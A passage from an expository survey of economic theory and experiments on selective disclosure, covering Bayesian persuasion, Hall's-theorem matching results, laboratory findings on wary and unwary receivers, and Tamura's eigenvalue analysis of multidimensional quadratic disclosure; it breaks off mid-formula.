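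Without commitment, though, she doesn't have to toss a fair coin. Showing X₁ first is also an equilibrium, meaning that neither side gains by changing only its own behavior, and the receiver prefers it. If his payoff is the sum when he acts and 0 otherwise, the coin toss gives him 1/4 × (2 − 1 − 1) = 0, and the fixed order gives him 1/4 × (2 − 1) = 1/4. Fishman and Hagerty found around 1990 that a receiver can gain from limiting which of several signals a sender may show. According to the account in an early draft of *Selected Facts* (Antić and Chakraborty, 2022), he may do best to put the signals in an arbitrary order and infer from the one he sees that all the earlier ones were unfavorable.

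### When selected facts get the principal everything she wants

The 2024 version of Antić and Chakraborty's *Selected Facts* gives a general treatment of a committed principal who must back each recommendation with a true fact of her choosing. There are finitely many states, and each has a list of facts that she can prove in it. If the facts are coordinates and she must show one, the list for (1, −2) is "X₁ = 1" and "X₂ = −2". She may also add any other message, so the rule only sets a minimum on what she proves. A fact rules out every state in which she couldn't have proved it, so she can pool two states only if they have a fact in common.

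The receiver accepts or rejects a proposal. He gets u(x) from accepting it in state x and 0 from rejecting it. In an agreement state, both sides want him to accept. In a conflict state, only the principal does. (There may also be states in which both prefer rejection, and these cause her no trouble.) For any set S of conflict states, let N(S) be the set of agreement states that share a fact with at least one state in S. Antić and Chakraborty prove that the principal can get her preferred decision in every state if and only if

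E[u | S ∪ N(S)] ≥ 0 for every non-empty set S of conflict states.

To win acceptance in a conflict state, the sender has to pool it with agreement states, where the receiver's gains make up for his loss. Only the gains in N(S) can offset the losses in S, so the condition is necessary. It is also sufficient, by Hall's marriage theorem of 1935. The theorem says that everyone in a group can be matched to a different acceptable partner if the members of every subgroup together find at least as many partners acceptable as there are members. Antić and Chakraborty cut each state into pieces of equal value, where a state's value is its probability times the size of the receiver's gain or loss, and match conflict pieces to agreement pieces. The receiver's expected payoff from each matched pair is exactly 0, so he accepts.

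Their example is a bill that helps or hurts each of three citizens. The receiver gets 2 from passing it if it helps all three, 1 if it helps two, −1 if it helps one and −2 if it helps nobody. The two states in which the bill affects all three citizens the same way have probability 1/6 each, and the other six have 1/9 each. The principal always wants the bill to pass, and she must prove how it affects one citizen of her choice.

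- If the bill helps exactly one citizen, she shows that citizen. If it helps all three, she shows one at random. After "the bill helps citizen 1", the receiver puts probability 2/3 on its helping nobody else and 1/3 on its helping everyone, so his expected payoff is −2/3 + 2/3 = 0.
- If the bill hurts exactly one citizen, she shows that citizen. If it hurts all three, she shows one at random. After "the bill hurts citizen 1", he puts probability 2/3 on its helping the other two and 1/3 on its hurting everyone, so his expected payoff is again 0.

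The bill always passes, and proof that it hurts someone counts as evidence in its favor. The receiver would also have been just willing to pass it with no evidence, so he gains nothing from requiring the sender to prove something. If she always had to report on citizen 1, he would pass the bill only when it helps citizen 1, which happens half the time, and his expected payoff would be 4/9. Requiring her to prove two facts would also keep the bill from always passing. When the bill hurts everyone, she could prove only that it hurts two particular citizens, and he wants to reject any bill that hurts two or more.

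### The best compromise when she cannot have everything

The condition fails in the two-coordinate example because (−2, −2) shares no coordinate with (1, 1), the only agreement state, but the matching still gives the best rule. We can split the states into pieces of size 1/4. State (1, 1) has probability 1/4 and a gain of 2, so it makes two pieces. States (1, −2) and (−2, 1) make one piece each, and (−2, −2) makes four. The best matching pairs the two pieces of (1, 1) with the two mixed states and leaves the other four pieces unmatched. This is the coin-toss rule, with each side of the coin corresponding to one piece of (1, 1).

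When there aren't enough agreement pieces, the principal also has to decide which conflict states to give up. Antić and Chakraborty show that she must then find the matching with the greatest total weight, where the weight of a conflict piece is her payoff from acceptance per unit of the receiver's loss. Standard algorithms can do this. They also show that the best matching always has as many pairs as possible. If a larger matching exists, she can rearrange the pairs to match one more conflict piece while keeping the others matched, which raises her payoff.

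The receiver's payoff therefore doesn't depend on how strongly the principal feels about particular states. Suppose the available facts let her get the bill passed either when it helps only citizen 2 or when it helps only citizen 3, but not in both cases. Principals with different favorites will make different choices, but if the two states are equally likely and equally bad for the receiver, he loses the same amount either way. He is indifferent to how much the principal can prove about the citizen she favors.

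He does gain from restricting her choice. If he can announce in advance which facts he will accept, she has to show one coordinate, and every combination of coordinate values is possible, he does best to name one coordinate and accept nothing else. He should name the one he would inspect if he could look at only one himself. In the two-coordinate example, this raises his payoff from 0 to 1/4 and lowers the probability that he acts from 3/4 to 1/2. (The earlier figure for a fixed coordinate was 3/5 because the principal could blur her report, whereas here she must show the exact value.)

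This advice can fail if some combinations of scores are impossible. Antić and Chakraborty give an example with two aspects, each scored from 0 to 3, in which at least one score is always 2 or 3. The receiver does best to accept only a score of 2 or 3, on either aspect, as evidence. The principal still has a choice when both scores are high, but she can match only two conflict states, compared with three if the receiver named one aspect.

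A principal who gets her preferred decision in every state needs no commitment, because she has no reason to depart from her rule. Otherwise commitment may matter, especially if she can gather evidence in secret. Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, study a sender who can privately run extra experiments and choose which results to show. If the receiver is unsure enough about how many she can run, and she could gain from showing results selectively after her best experiment, no equilibrium gives her the payoff she would get with commitment.

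### Wary and unwary receivers

So far the receiver has known the principal's rule and allowed for it. *Persuasion through Selective Disclosure* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Ottaviani, 2019) compares this "wary" receiver with an "unwary" one, who thinks the principal chose what to show at random. The principal is a firm, and the receiver is a consumer who values the two attributes of its product at u₁ and u₂, which are independent draws from the same continuous distribution. He buys if he expects u₁ + u₂ to exceed R, the value of his best alternative. The firm can show him only one attribute because his attention or the advertising space is limited.

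A firm that knows nothing about the consumer's tastes shows an attribute at random, while one that has collected data about him shows the attribute he values more. For example, ski resorts on Facebook advertise family activities to married users with children, and snowboarding and parties to younger users.

Suppose both values are uniform on [0, 1] and the firm shows the larger one, which is 0.8. The wary consumer reasons as the loan officer did earlier and estimates the other value at 0.4, for a total of 1.2. The unwary consumer estimates it at 0.5, for a total of 1.3. Hoffmann and colleagues derive the distributions of these estimates, and the table gives the resulting probabilities of a sale for three values of R. The last two columns give the consumer's expected payoff in excess of R.

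| R | Sale, random attribute | Sale, larger attribute, wary | Sale, larger attribute, unwary | Payoff above R, random attribute | Payoff above R, larger attribute, wary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.405 | 0.432 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.148 |
| 1.25 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.031 | 0.039 |

The wary consumer does better when the firm is selective, whatever his alternative. He sees only the larger value but learns something about both. Hoffmann and colleagues separate the effect of seeing a larger value from the effect of inferring something about the hidden one. Only a wary consumer makes that inference, and it never hurts him. With the uniform distribution, the effect of seeing a larger value is zero, so the unwary consumer gets the same payoff as he would from seeing a random attribute. He buys more often, but the gains from his extra good purchases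 exactly offset the losses from his extra bad ones.

For other distributions, the unwary consumer may gain or lose. If the density is symmetric with a single peak, he gains when R is above the average value of the product and loses when R is below it. Selection leads him to buy in extra cases where one value is high and the other low. When R is high, the good purchases among these lie closer to the center of the distribution than the bad ones, so the good ones are more likely.

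A wary consumer gains from selection under most of the standard distributions, including the normal and the exponential. Selection spreads out his estimates without changing their average, and more spread-out estimates are worth more to someone who can walk away. He can lose if the distribution has a thick enough lower tail. He also loses in the two-valued example, which isn't continuous, where a coordinate shown at random gives him 1/4 and the coin-toss rule gives him 0. The order reverses if he needs an expected sum of only −3 to act, because he then wants to avoid only (−2, −2), and selection reveals exactly that state.

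A firm always wants to collect the data in secret, because a consumer who doesn't suspect it will value the product more highly. In equilibrium wary consumers do suspect it, and the firm may end up worse off. In the table, when R is 0.6, the probability of a sale falls from 0.90 to 0.84. Such a firm would like to promise not to look, and Hoffmann and colleagues point out that a privacy law requiring the consumer's consent can make that promise credible, though this leaves the consumer worse off. With enough competing firms, each prefers to be selective even if it can commit, because a consumer with good alternatives buys only what looks very good. They find the strongest case for regulation when a monopolist uses the data to set personal prices for unwary consumers.

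The principal can also do better than the unrestricted optimum when the receiver is unwary. If the cutoff in the two-coordinate example is raised from 0 to 0.4, an unrestricted principal succeeds with probability at most 15/28, or about 0.54, against a receiver who reasons correctly. An unwary receiver who sees a 1 estimates the sum at 1/2 and acts, so the principal succeeds with probability 3/4, even though the sum averages 0 in those cases. The earlier result that no limit can help a committed principal assumes that the receiver interprets her messages correctly.

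### What receivers infer in the laboratory

Receivers in the laboratory adjust for selective disclosure, but not enough. *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026, *Review of Economic Studies*) reports an experiment that paired 414 students at Columbia and New York University as senders and receivers. An urn was red or yellow with equal probability. The sender saw its color and some balls drawn from it, and could show the receiver a few of the balls but couldn't misreport them. Each ball was marked with a letter from A to D. In the red urn, 45 percent of balls were A and 10 percent were D. In the yellow urn, 10 percent were A and 45 percent were D. The receiver stated the probability that the urn was red and earned more for accuracy, while the sender earned more the higher that stated probability was.

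Each subject played 30 rounds of one of six versions, and the analysis uses the last 15. The sender could show at most one ball or at most three, and the number she saw was either equal to that limit, 10 or 50. The receiver knew both numbers. The balls are repeated measurements of one fact, not separate dimensions, but the receiver faces the same problem of interpreting what the sender leaves out.

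The table gives the correlation between the urn's color and the receiver's guess as theory predicts it, as it would have been if receivers had responded correctly to what senders did, and as observed.

| Balls she may show | Balls she sees | Predicted | With correct inference | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.26 |
| 1 | 50 | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.23 |
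| 3 | 3 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 10 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 50 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.15 |

More choice for the sender can make her message more informative. With 10 balls, a sender with a red urn can show three As about 90 percent of the time, and one with a yellow urn only 7 percent of the time. In the experiment, cutting the sender's choice from 10 balls to 3 reduced the information in her messages from 0.82 to 0.73, though the receivers' actual guesses barely changed. A recruiter who tells candidates which parts of their experience to report, instead of letting them choose, may therefore learn less. But too much choice can make messages less informative. With 50 balls, the yellow urn also yields three As 89 percent of the time, so the receiver learns very little from seeing them.

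Most senders showed their best balls, as predicted. When they could show one ball and saw 10 or 50, they almost always showed one. A minority, whom Farina and colleagues call deception-averse, showed their best balls when the urn was red but often showed poor ones when it was yellow. They made up 17 percent of senders in the version where senders could show three of 50 balls, and earned about 51 points a round there, compared with 65 for those who played close to the prediction. This minority is the main reason senders conveyed more information than theory predicts when they had 50 balls to choose from.

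Receivers were more skeptical when the sender had more to choose from. After a single A, the average guess was 82 percent if the sender had seen only that ball, which is correct, and 64 percent if she had seen 50. Farina and colleagues tested whether receivers were skeptical enough by comparing messages with equally good letters. When senders could show one ball and saw 10 instead of 1, guesses fell by about 19 points, but they should have fallen by 29 given how senders behaved. Guesses were too high on average in all six versions, by 5 to 12 points. Receivers made mistakes of similar size whether senders had selected the evidence or withheld it, but selection did more damage overall because it was much more common.

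*Hiding a Flaw?* (Farina and Leccese 2025) tested whether a second dimension makes receivers more suspicious of what they don't see. In the experiment, 120 students at the University of Maryland played 50 rounds without feedback. Half played a game in which the sender had one secret number from 1 to 5, and the other half played a game in which she had two independent ones. The sender could reveal any or all of her numbers but couldn't lie. The receiver guessed each number, and the sender wanted the guesses to be high.

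There was no limit on disclosure here, so receivers should have treated every omission as bad news. If they guessed 3 for a hidden number, a sender with a 4 or a 5 would reveal it. Hidden numbers would then be lower on average, so a sender with a 3 would reveal hers, and so on down to 1. (Under a one-dimension limit, the same inference is weaker. In the coin-toss rule, "X₁ = 1" lowers the estimate of X₂ to −1 and not to −2, because the principal couldn't have shown both.)

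Senders with two numbers disclosed 33.4 percent of their bad numbers (1s and 2s), compared with 16.5 percent for senders with one number. Senders with two numbers revealed exactly one in 37 percent of rounds, and in 87 percent of those rounds the hidden number was no higher than the revealed one. When Farina and Leccese asked them to predict the receiver's guess, senders expected 1.75 for a hidden number if they revealed the other, and 1.97 if they hid both.

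Receivers didn't respond this way. With one secret number, they guessed 2.25 on average when the sender hid it, but the true average was 1.79. With two, they guessed 2.58 for hidden numbers, although the true average was still below 2. Seeing one number and not the other made them no more suspicious than seeing neither, and they often thought the hidden number might be higher than the one they saw. Senders overestimated how suspicious receivers would be and revealed more low numbers than was profitable.

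## When does an unrestricted principal reveal only one combination of the dimensions?

When the receiver can only accept or reject, the principal's payoff jumps at a cutoff. If he instead chooses a quantity, such as how much to buy or invest, her payoff is often a quadratic function of his posterior mean. For that case, Tamura (2012), in *A Theory of Multidimensional Information Disclosure*, calculated how many combinations of the dimensions she should reveal when the state has any number of coordinates. If the state is Gaussian (normally distributed), she reveals one combination for each positive eigenvalue of a matrix that describes her payoff, so she reveals only one when exactly one eigenvalue is positive.

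### Why only variances matter

The one-coordinate case shows where the quadratic payoff comes from. In *Strategic Gaussian Signaling under Linear Sensitivity Mismatch* (Munif, Varma and Lasaulce, 2026), a receiver announces his best estimate u of a number x, and the principal wants the announcement to be close to ax. Her expected loss is E(ax − u)². Because u is the expected value of x given the message, E[xu] = E[u²], so the loss equals a²E[x²] + (1 − 2a)E[u²]. She controls only E[u²], which rises as the receiver learns more, so she reveals everything if a is above 1/2 and nothing if it is below. If she wants the announcement to be close to ax + b, the constant b does not affect what she reveals, because no disclosure rule can change the average estimate.

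Now let the state x have several coordinates, each with mean zero, and let x̂ be the receiver's posterior mean. Tamura assumes that the principal's expected payoff is a constant plus the expected value of x̂′Vx̂, where V is a symmetric matrix of weights. With two coordinates,

x̂′Vx̂ = V₁₁x̂₁² + 2V₁₂x̂₁x̂₂ + V₂₂x̂₂².

This form holds whenever the receiver's action is linear in his estimates and the principal's utility is quadratic in the action and the state.

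If she reveals nothing, both estimates stay at zero, so the gain from a rule is the expected value of x̂′Vx̂. Taking expectations turns the squares into variances and the product into a covariance. With Σ̂ for the variance matrix of the posterior mean, the result for any number of coordinates is

gain = trace(VΣ̂),

where the trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Two rules that produce the same Σ̂ are worth the same to her, however different their messages look.

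Bayes' rule limits which Σ̂ she can produce. The prior variance matrix Σ is the sum of Σ̂ and the average variance matrix that remains after the message. Every variance matrix A is positive semidefinite, meaning that z′Az is at least zero for every vector z, because z′Az is the variance of the weighted sum z′x when A is the variance matrix of x. So both Σ̂ and Σ − Σ̂ must be positive semidefinite. In other words, for every weighted sum of the coordinates, the variance a message explains must lie between zero and the prior variance.

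The constraint creates a trade-off between variance and covariance. With two coordinates it implies

(σ₁₂ − σ̂₁₂)² ≤ (σ₁₁ − σ̂₁₁)(σ₂₂ − σ̂₂₂).

A principal who wants the two estimates to move together more than the coordinates do must leave part of each coordinate's variance unexplained.

### What the eigenvalues measure

Any symmetric matrix V has a set of perpendicular eigenvectors, and along each one x̂′Vx̂ equals the eigenvalue times the squared distance from zero. In an example from Tamura, V has 1s on the diagonal and 2s off it, so the payoff is x̂₁² + 4x̂₁x̂₂ + x̂₂². At the point (t, t) the payoff is 6t² and the squared distance is 2t², so the eigenvalue is 3. At (t, −t) the payoff is −2t², so the eigenvalue is −1. The principal therefore gains when the receiver's two estimates move together and loses when they move in opposite directions.

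A matrix is positive semidefinite if none of its eigenvalues is negative, and negative semidefinite if none is positive. Tamura proves that full disclosure is optimal exactly when V is positive semidefinite, and no disclosure exactly when V is negative semidefinite. He assumes that the state has a density on a convex region with a non-empty interior. The "if" direction of each result is familiar, since the payoff is convex in the first case and concave in the second.

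For the other half, he shows how to improve on full disclosure when some eigenvalue is negative. In the example, the principal can write the state as β(1, 1) + γ(1, −1), where β is the average of the coordinates and γ is half their difference, and reveal only β. Suppose the coordinates are independent and uniform on [−1/2, 1/2], so each has variance 1/12. She then gains (1 + 1)/12 = 1/6 from full disclosure. If she reveals only β, both estimates equal β, which has variance 1/24, so she gains 6/24 = 1/4.

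The principal can also do better than revealing nothing whenever some eigenvalue is positive. Tamura uses the Borsuk-Ulam theorem to show that she can cut the state space in two so that the averages of both parts lie along a direction in which her payoff is positive. She then gains by telling the receiver which part contains the state.

### An upper bound, and when a linear rule reaches it

If V has eigenvalues of both signs, the best rule also depends on how much the state varies in each direction. Tamura therefore rescales the state so that it has variance 1 in every direction. The rescaling uses Σ^(1/2), the positive semidefinite matrix whose square is Σ. For independent coordinates, it has their standard deviations on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The payoff matrix in the new units is

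W = Σ^(1/2) V Σ^(1/2).

Let ωᵢ be the i-th eigenvalue of W, and let zᵢ be the share of the variance along the i-th eigenvector that the message explains. The gain is the sum of ωᵢzᵢ over i, and each zᵢ lies between 0 and 1. The principal would like to set zᵢ to 1 where ωᵢ is positive and to 0 where it is negative, so no rule can gain more than the sum of the positive eigenvalues of W.

To reach this bound, she has to reveal everything along the good directions without moving the receiver's estimates along the bad ones. She can do this if the state is Gaussian, because the rescaled state's components along different eigenvectors are then independent. She announces the components with positive eigenvalues, each a weighted sum of the original coordinates, and the receiver learns nothing about the rest. This linear rule is the best of all rules, including nonlinear and randomized ones.

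She reveals as many combinations as there are positive eigenvalues, and is indifferent about any component whose eigenvalue is zero. By a theorem of Sylvester, W and V have the same number of positive eigenvalues as long as Σ is invertible. The prior therefore affects which combinations she reveals, but not how many.

The number of combinations the principal reveals depends less on the number of coordinates than on the signs of the payoff matrix's eigenvalues. Suppose there are 200 independent Gaussian coordinates with variance 1, and the payoff is the square of the sum of the estimates minus the sum of their squares. The eigenvalue is 199 along the direction in which all coordinates move together and −1 along the other 199 directions, so the principal reveals only the total. If the payoff has the opposite sign, she reveals the other 199 combinations and hides only the total.

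Correlation between the coordinates changes the weights in the combination the principal reveals. In a two-coordinate example from Munif and colleagues, she wants the receiver's estimates to be close to 0.8x₁ and 0.2x₂. By the one-coordinate calculation, she gains 0.6 per unit of variance in his estimate of x₁ and loses 0.6 per unit in his estimate of x₂. The coordinates have variances 1 and 1.5. If they are independent, she reveals only x₁. If their covariance is 0.3, x₁ also carries information about x₂, and her best message works out to about x₁ − 0.12x₂. Subtracting a little of x₂ makes the message less informative about x₂ and raises her gain to 0.578, from 0.546 if she revealed x₁ alone.

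### Two agents who want to coordinate

Tamura's main example has a principal who employs two agents to sell her products. Agent i chooses a target aᵢ, and wants it to be close both to his local market condition xᵢ and to the other agent's target. If the agents' coordination weight is 1, he loses

(aᵢ − xᵢ)² + (a₁ − a₂)².

The principal loses (a₁ − x₁)² + (a₂ − x₂)² + δ(a₁ − a₂)², where δ is her own coordination weight. She sends both agents the same message. The market conditions are independent and uniform on [−1/2, 1/2].

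In equilibrium each agent puts weight 2/3 on the estimate of his own market and 1/3 on the estimate of the other's.

- If she reveals nothing, both agents choose 0, and her expected loss is 2/12, or 9/54.
- If she reveals everything, each target misses its market condition by a third of the difference between x₁ and x₂, and the two targets are also a third of that difference apart. The squared difference averages 1/6, so each of these squared gaps averages 1/54. Her loss is (2 + δ)/54 and her gain is (7 − δ)/54.
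- If she reveals only the average of x₁ and x₂, both agents choose it, so their targets never differ. Each misses by half the difference, for a total loss of 2 × 1/24 = 1/12. Her gain is 1/12, whatever δ is.

| Principal's coordination weight δ | Gain from full disclosure | Gain from disclosing the average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.111 | 0.083 |
| 2 | 0.093 | 0.083 |
| 2.5 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| 4 | 0.056 | 0.083 |
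| 8 | −0.019 | 0.083 |

The principal switches from full disclosure to disclosing only the average when δ passes 2.5, and above 7 full disclosure is even worse than silence. No other rule does better, because each of these rules, on its side of the switch, reaches the upper bound on the gain, which is the sum of the positive eigenvalues of W. In this example V has eigenvalue 1 along (1, 1) and (5 − 2δ)/9 along (1, −1), and the second is negative when δ exceeds 2.5. The eigenvalues of W are these multiplied by 1/12, the variance of each coordinate. Below 2.5 the positive ones add up to (7 − δ)/54, and above it the only positive one is 1/12, which match the gains in the table.

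At δ = 2 the principal's loss is the sum of the agents' losses, and she still tells them everything. She starts to withhold information only when she cares at least a quarter more about coordination than the two agents combined. She then hides the difference between the markets, because the agents would respond to it by choosing different targets.

The uniform state isn't Gaussian, but revealing the average still reaches the bound. The two coordinates are interchangeable, so an agent who learns the average has the same estimate for both markets.

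The result also depends on the message being public. *LQG Information Design* (Miyashita and Ui, 2025) studies a designer who can send each agent a private message in games with quadratic payoffs and a Gaussian state. It finds that she loses nothing by using only Gaussian messages. If she maximizes the agents' total payoff, their actions together reveal the whole state, even though each agent may know only part of it.

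### Baits and switches

In *Optimal Information Disclosure*, Rayo and Segal (2010) study a principal who draws a "prospect" with two features, its profitability to her and its relevance to the receiver. The receiver accepts if the prospect's expected relevance exceeds his opportunity cost, which the principal doesn't know. If that cost is uniform on [0, 1] and independent of the prospect, he accepts with probability equal to the expected relevance. After each message, her expected payoff is therefore expected relevance times expected profit.

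Suppose the prospect is equally likely to be a "bait" with profit 0.1 and relevance 0.9, a "switch" with profit 0.9 and relevance 0.1, or a "star" with 1 for both. The principal's expected payoff is (0.09 + 0.09 + 1)/3 = 0.393 under full disclosure and (2/3)² = 0.444 under no disclosure. If she reveals stars and pools baits with switches, the pool has expected profit and relevance of 0.5 each, and she gets 2/3 × 0.25 + 1/3 × 1 = 0.5. The baits make the receiver willing to accept some switches, which are more profitable than baits.

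The messages in an optimal rule are ordered, which means that if one message has higher expected relevance than another, its expected profit is at least as high. To see why, suppose two messages have probabilities p and q. Merging them changes her payoff by

−(pq/(p + q)) × (difference in expected relevance) × (difference in expected profit).

If one message is better on relevance and the other on profit, this is positive, so she should merge them. If the prospects themselves are ordered, such as (0.2, 0.1), (0.5, 0.6) and (0.9, 0.8), full disclosure is best. V has a negative eigenvalue here, but this doesn't contradict Tamura's test, because the test assumes a continuous state on a convex region, which always contains prospects that are not ordered.

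Because x̂₁x̂₂ = (x̂₁ + x̂₂)²/4 − (x̂₁ − x̂₂)²/4, the principal wants the receiver to know as much as possible about the sum of the two features and as little as possible about their difference. Dworczak and Kolotilin point out that every quadratic payoff in two dimensions with one positive and one negative eigenvalue becomes a product after a change of axes. The same trade-off therefore arises in every two-dimensional quadratic case where neither full disclosure nor silence is optimal.

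Wang works out the case in which both features are independent and uniform on [0, 1]. The principal is a platform that earns a commission p if a consumer buys a product worth v to him. Full disclosure and no disclosure both yield 1/4 (6/24). Revealing v + p yields 7/24, because the consumer's two estimates are then equal and the difference term vanishes. This is the maximum payoff, and every optimal rule produces the same posterior means. The principal can also reveal the distance between v and p without changing the consumer's estimates, as long as she doesn't reveal which is larger. No rule with a finite number of messages achieves the maximum, since it would have to pool different values of v + p.

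If the two features are Gaussian with standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, the principal's best message is x₁/σ₁ + x₂/σ₂ for any imperfect correlation ρ between the features. Her gain is σ₁σ₂(1 + ρ)/2, compared with ρσ₁σ₂ from full disclosure.

### When no weighted sum is best

If the state is not Gaussian, the principal may be unable to reach the upper bound. In Tamura's example, the coordinates are again independent and uniform on [−1/2, 1/2], and V has first row (1, 1) and second row (1, 0). The payoff is x̂₁² + 2x̂₁x̂₂, and the bound is (1 + √5)/24, or about 0.1348. The table gives the gain from several linear rules.

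| What the principal reveals | Gain |
|---|---|
| x₁ alone, or both coordinates | 0.0833 |
| x₁ + x₂ | 0.1250 |
| x₁ + 0.618x₂ (optimal if the state were Gaussian) | 0.1325 |
| 3x₁ + 2x₂ (best weighted sum) | 0.1327 |
| Upper bound | 0.1348 |

The bound requires the receiver's two estimates to stay in a fixed ratio after every message, which doesn't happen when the state space is a square. When 3x₁ + 2x₂ is between −1/2 and 1/2, every value of x₂ is equally likely, so his estimate of x₂ stays at 0 while his estimate of x₁ changes. Outside that range both estimates change, so the path of posterior means has a kink at each end of the range.

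Dworczak and Kolotilin show that this rules out a linear optimum. After the change of axes that turns the payoff into a product, revealing ax₁ + x₂, with a > 0, is optimal if and only if the posterior means lie on a straight line of slope a. The best rule in Tamura's example is therefore nonlinear, and its gain lies between 0.1327 and 0.1348. The best weighted sum loses at most 1.6 percent of that gain, but with other priors and payoffs the optimal reduction can be markedly curved.

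Whether a linear rule is best can also depend on the receiver using Bayes' rule. Langbort (2022) considers a model with quadratic payoffs and a prior that is the same in every direction, where the principal assumes only that the receiver behaves almost like a Bayesian. The principal's best rule may then not be linear.

### Firms, central banks and campaigns

Tamura applies the eigenvalue test to a monopolist that sells at a fixed price and privately observes shocks to its product's quality and cost. Consumers buy more when they expect higher quality, and the firm wants them to buy more when its cost is low. The firm's gain is minus the covariance between consumers' estimates of quality and cost. This quadratic form has one positive eigenvalue, so the firm reveals one combination. If the shocks are independent and Gaussian with equal variances, it reveals quality minus cost. The disclosure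 rule that maximizes total welfare also reveals a single combination, but with a weight of 1.618 on quality, so the firm's own choice reveals too little about quality.

A central bank faces a similar choice in his two-period model, with a shock to employment and a shock to the bank's employment target. It can stabilize employment today by responding to the target shock minus the employment shock, but its response reveals information about that difference. The public then forms expectations about the same difference tomorrow, which makes future policy less effective. The gain today and the loss tomorrow each depend on one combination of the shocks. If the shocks fade at different rates, these combinations differ, and V has one positive and one negative eigenvalue. Suppose the target shock is permanent, the employment shock lasts one period and the two have equal variance. With a weight of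 1 on employment and a discount factor of 0.9, the bank reveals 0.33 times the target shock, minus the employment shock, so it puts less weight on the permanent shock.

In his model of an election, a ruling party chooses to reveal a single original coordinate. The party knows its candidate's policy stance and general competence, which are independent. There are two groups of voters, one on each side of the political center. News of competence moves both groups in the same direction, while news about the candidate's stance attracts one and repels the other. If the groups disagree, the candidate wins with probability ψ. The party's gain is then proportional to

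(1 − 2ψ) × (variance of the competence estimate − variance of the stance estimate).

If ψ is above 1/2, the party needs to win over only one of the groups and wants them to disagree, so it reveals only the candidate's stance. If ψ is below 1/2, it reveals only his competence. Neither result requires a Gaussian state, because learning about one of two independent coordinates doesn't change the estimate of the other. The party would do just as well if it could report on only one coordinate of its choice.

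## When does a one-dimension limit change the best disclosure, and by how much?

If the state is Gaussian and the principal's payoff is quadratic, an index limit, which lets her report only one weighted sum of the coordinates, lowers her best payoff whenever the payoff matrix has two or more positive eigenvalues. A coordinate limit, which lets her report only one coordinate, lowers it in almost every case where she can gain from disclosure. We can measure each loss by comparing her gain from the best unrestricted rule with her gain from the best report under that limit. Tamura calculates only the unrestricted gain, but the other two follow from his formulas in a few lines.

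### One formula for both limits

As before, the state x has mean zero and variance matrix Σ, the payoff is x̂′Vx̂, and W = Σ^(1/2) V Σ^(1/2). Suppose the message may depend only on the weighted sum m = a′x, where a is a vector of weights. The receiver forms an estimate m̂ of m. By Tamura's formula for linear rules, his estimate of the whole state is then

x̂ = m̂ × Σa / (a′Σa).

The formula holds for any message about m, however vague, because the part of a Gaussian state that m does not predict is independent of m.

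The receiver's estimates of all the coordinates therefore move in fixed proportions, and the payoff is a constant times m̂². Its expected value is the same constant times the variance of m̂, which the principal can set anywhere between 0 (silence) and a′Σa (revealing m exactly). Since her payoff is linear in that variance, one of the two ends is always best. She reveals m exactly if the constant is positive and nothing if it is negative. Rounding m, adding noise to it or pooling some of its values never helps. Revealing m exactly gives

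gain = a′ΣVΣa / a′Σa.

For a report on coordinate i, the vector a has a 1 in place i and zeros elsewhere, so the gain is (ΣVΣ)ᵢᵢ / Σᵢᵢ. With two coordinates of variance 1 and correlation ρ, reporting x₁ gains

V₁₁ + 2ρV₁₂ + ρ²V₂₂.

When the receiver's estimate of x₁ rises by 1, his estimate of x₂ rises by ρ. The formula gives the payoff at those two estimates.

Under an index limit the principal also chooses the weights. If we write b = Σ^(1/2)a, the gain becomes b′Wb / b′b, which is a weighted average of the eigenvalues of W. The weight on each eigenvalue is the squared cosine of the angle between b and its eigenvector. She does best to put all the weight on the largest eigenvalue, by choosing a = Σ^(−1/2)q, where q is the corresponding eigenvector. The best gains are therefore:

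- **Unrestricted:** the sum of the positive eigenvalues of W.
- **Index limit:** the largest eigenvalue of W, or 0 if none is positive.
- **Coordinate limit:** the largest of the numbers (ΣVΣ)ᵢᵢ / Σᵢᵢ, or 0 if none is positive.

The gain from reporting one coordinate is also a weighted average of the eigenvalues, but the prior fixes one set of weights for each coordinate, and the sender can only choose among those sets.

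### When a limit costs nothing

The index limit lowers the sender's expected payoff by the sum of all the positive eigenvalues of W except the largest. It therefore causes no loss exactly when W has at most one positive eigenvalue. Since V has as many positive eigenvalues as W, the payoff function alone determines whether the limit causes a loss, but the size of the loss also depends on the prior.

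The coordinate limit costs nothing in two situations. One is that W has no positive eigenvalue, so that silence is best anyway. The other is that W has exactly one positive eigenvalue and a report on a single coordinate puts all the weight on it. This happens when the eigenvector is proportional to Σ^(1/2)eᵢ, where eᵢ is the vector with a 1 in place i and zeros elsewhere. Substituting this into the eigenvector equation gives a simpler test, which is that

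VΣeᵢ = λeᵢ for some λ > 0.

In other words, column i of the matrix VΣ must be zero except for a positive entry in row i.

If the coordinates are independent, the test requires V to have no interaction terms between coordinate i and the others. Tamura's election example meets this condition, so the party loses nothing by reporting only on stance or only on competence.

Whether reporting one coordinate does as well as reporting the best index can depend on the correlation between the coordinates. Suppose the payoff is x̂₁² + x̂₁x̂₂ − x̂₂² and both variances are 1. If the coordinates are independent, reporting x₁ gains 1, while reporting the best index gains 1.118. If their correlation is 0.5, both gain 1.25. For any given estimate of x₁, the principal wants the estimate of x₂ to be half as large, and with a correlation of 0.5, a receiver who learns x₁ forms that estimate.

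The opposite effect appears in a privacy problem from Sayin and Başar (2019), *Bayesian Persuasion with State-Dependent Quadratic Cost Measures*, in which a sender wants to share a fact x while leaking as little as possible about a correlated private fact y. Her gain is the variance of the receiver's estimate of x minus the variance of his estimate of y. If x and y were independent, she would report x. If both have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.8, reporting x explains all of the variance of x but also 64 percent of the variance of y, so the gain is 0.36. The best index, x − 0.5y, explains 80 percent of the variance of x and only 20 percent of the variance of y, for a gain of 0.6. A message barred from depending on y therefore reveals more about y here than the best message that uses it.

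The test for the coordinate limit requires exact equalities, so a small change in V or in the correlation will usually break it. The loss is then small too. With two coordinates and eigenvalues λ > 0 > μ, the loss from reporting one coordinate is

(λ − μ) sin²θ,

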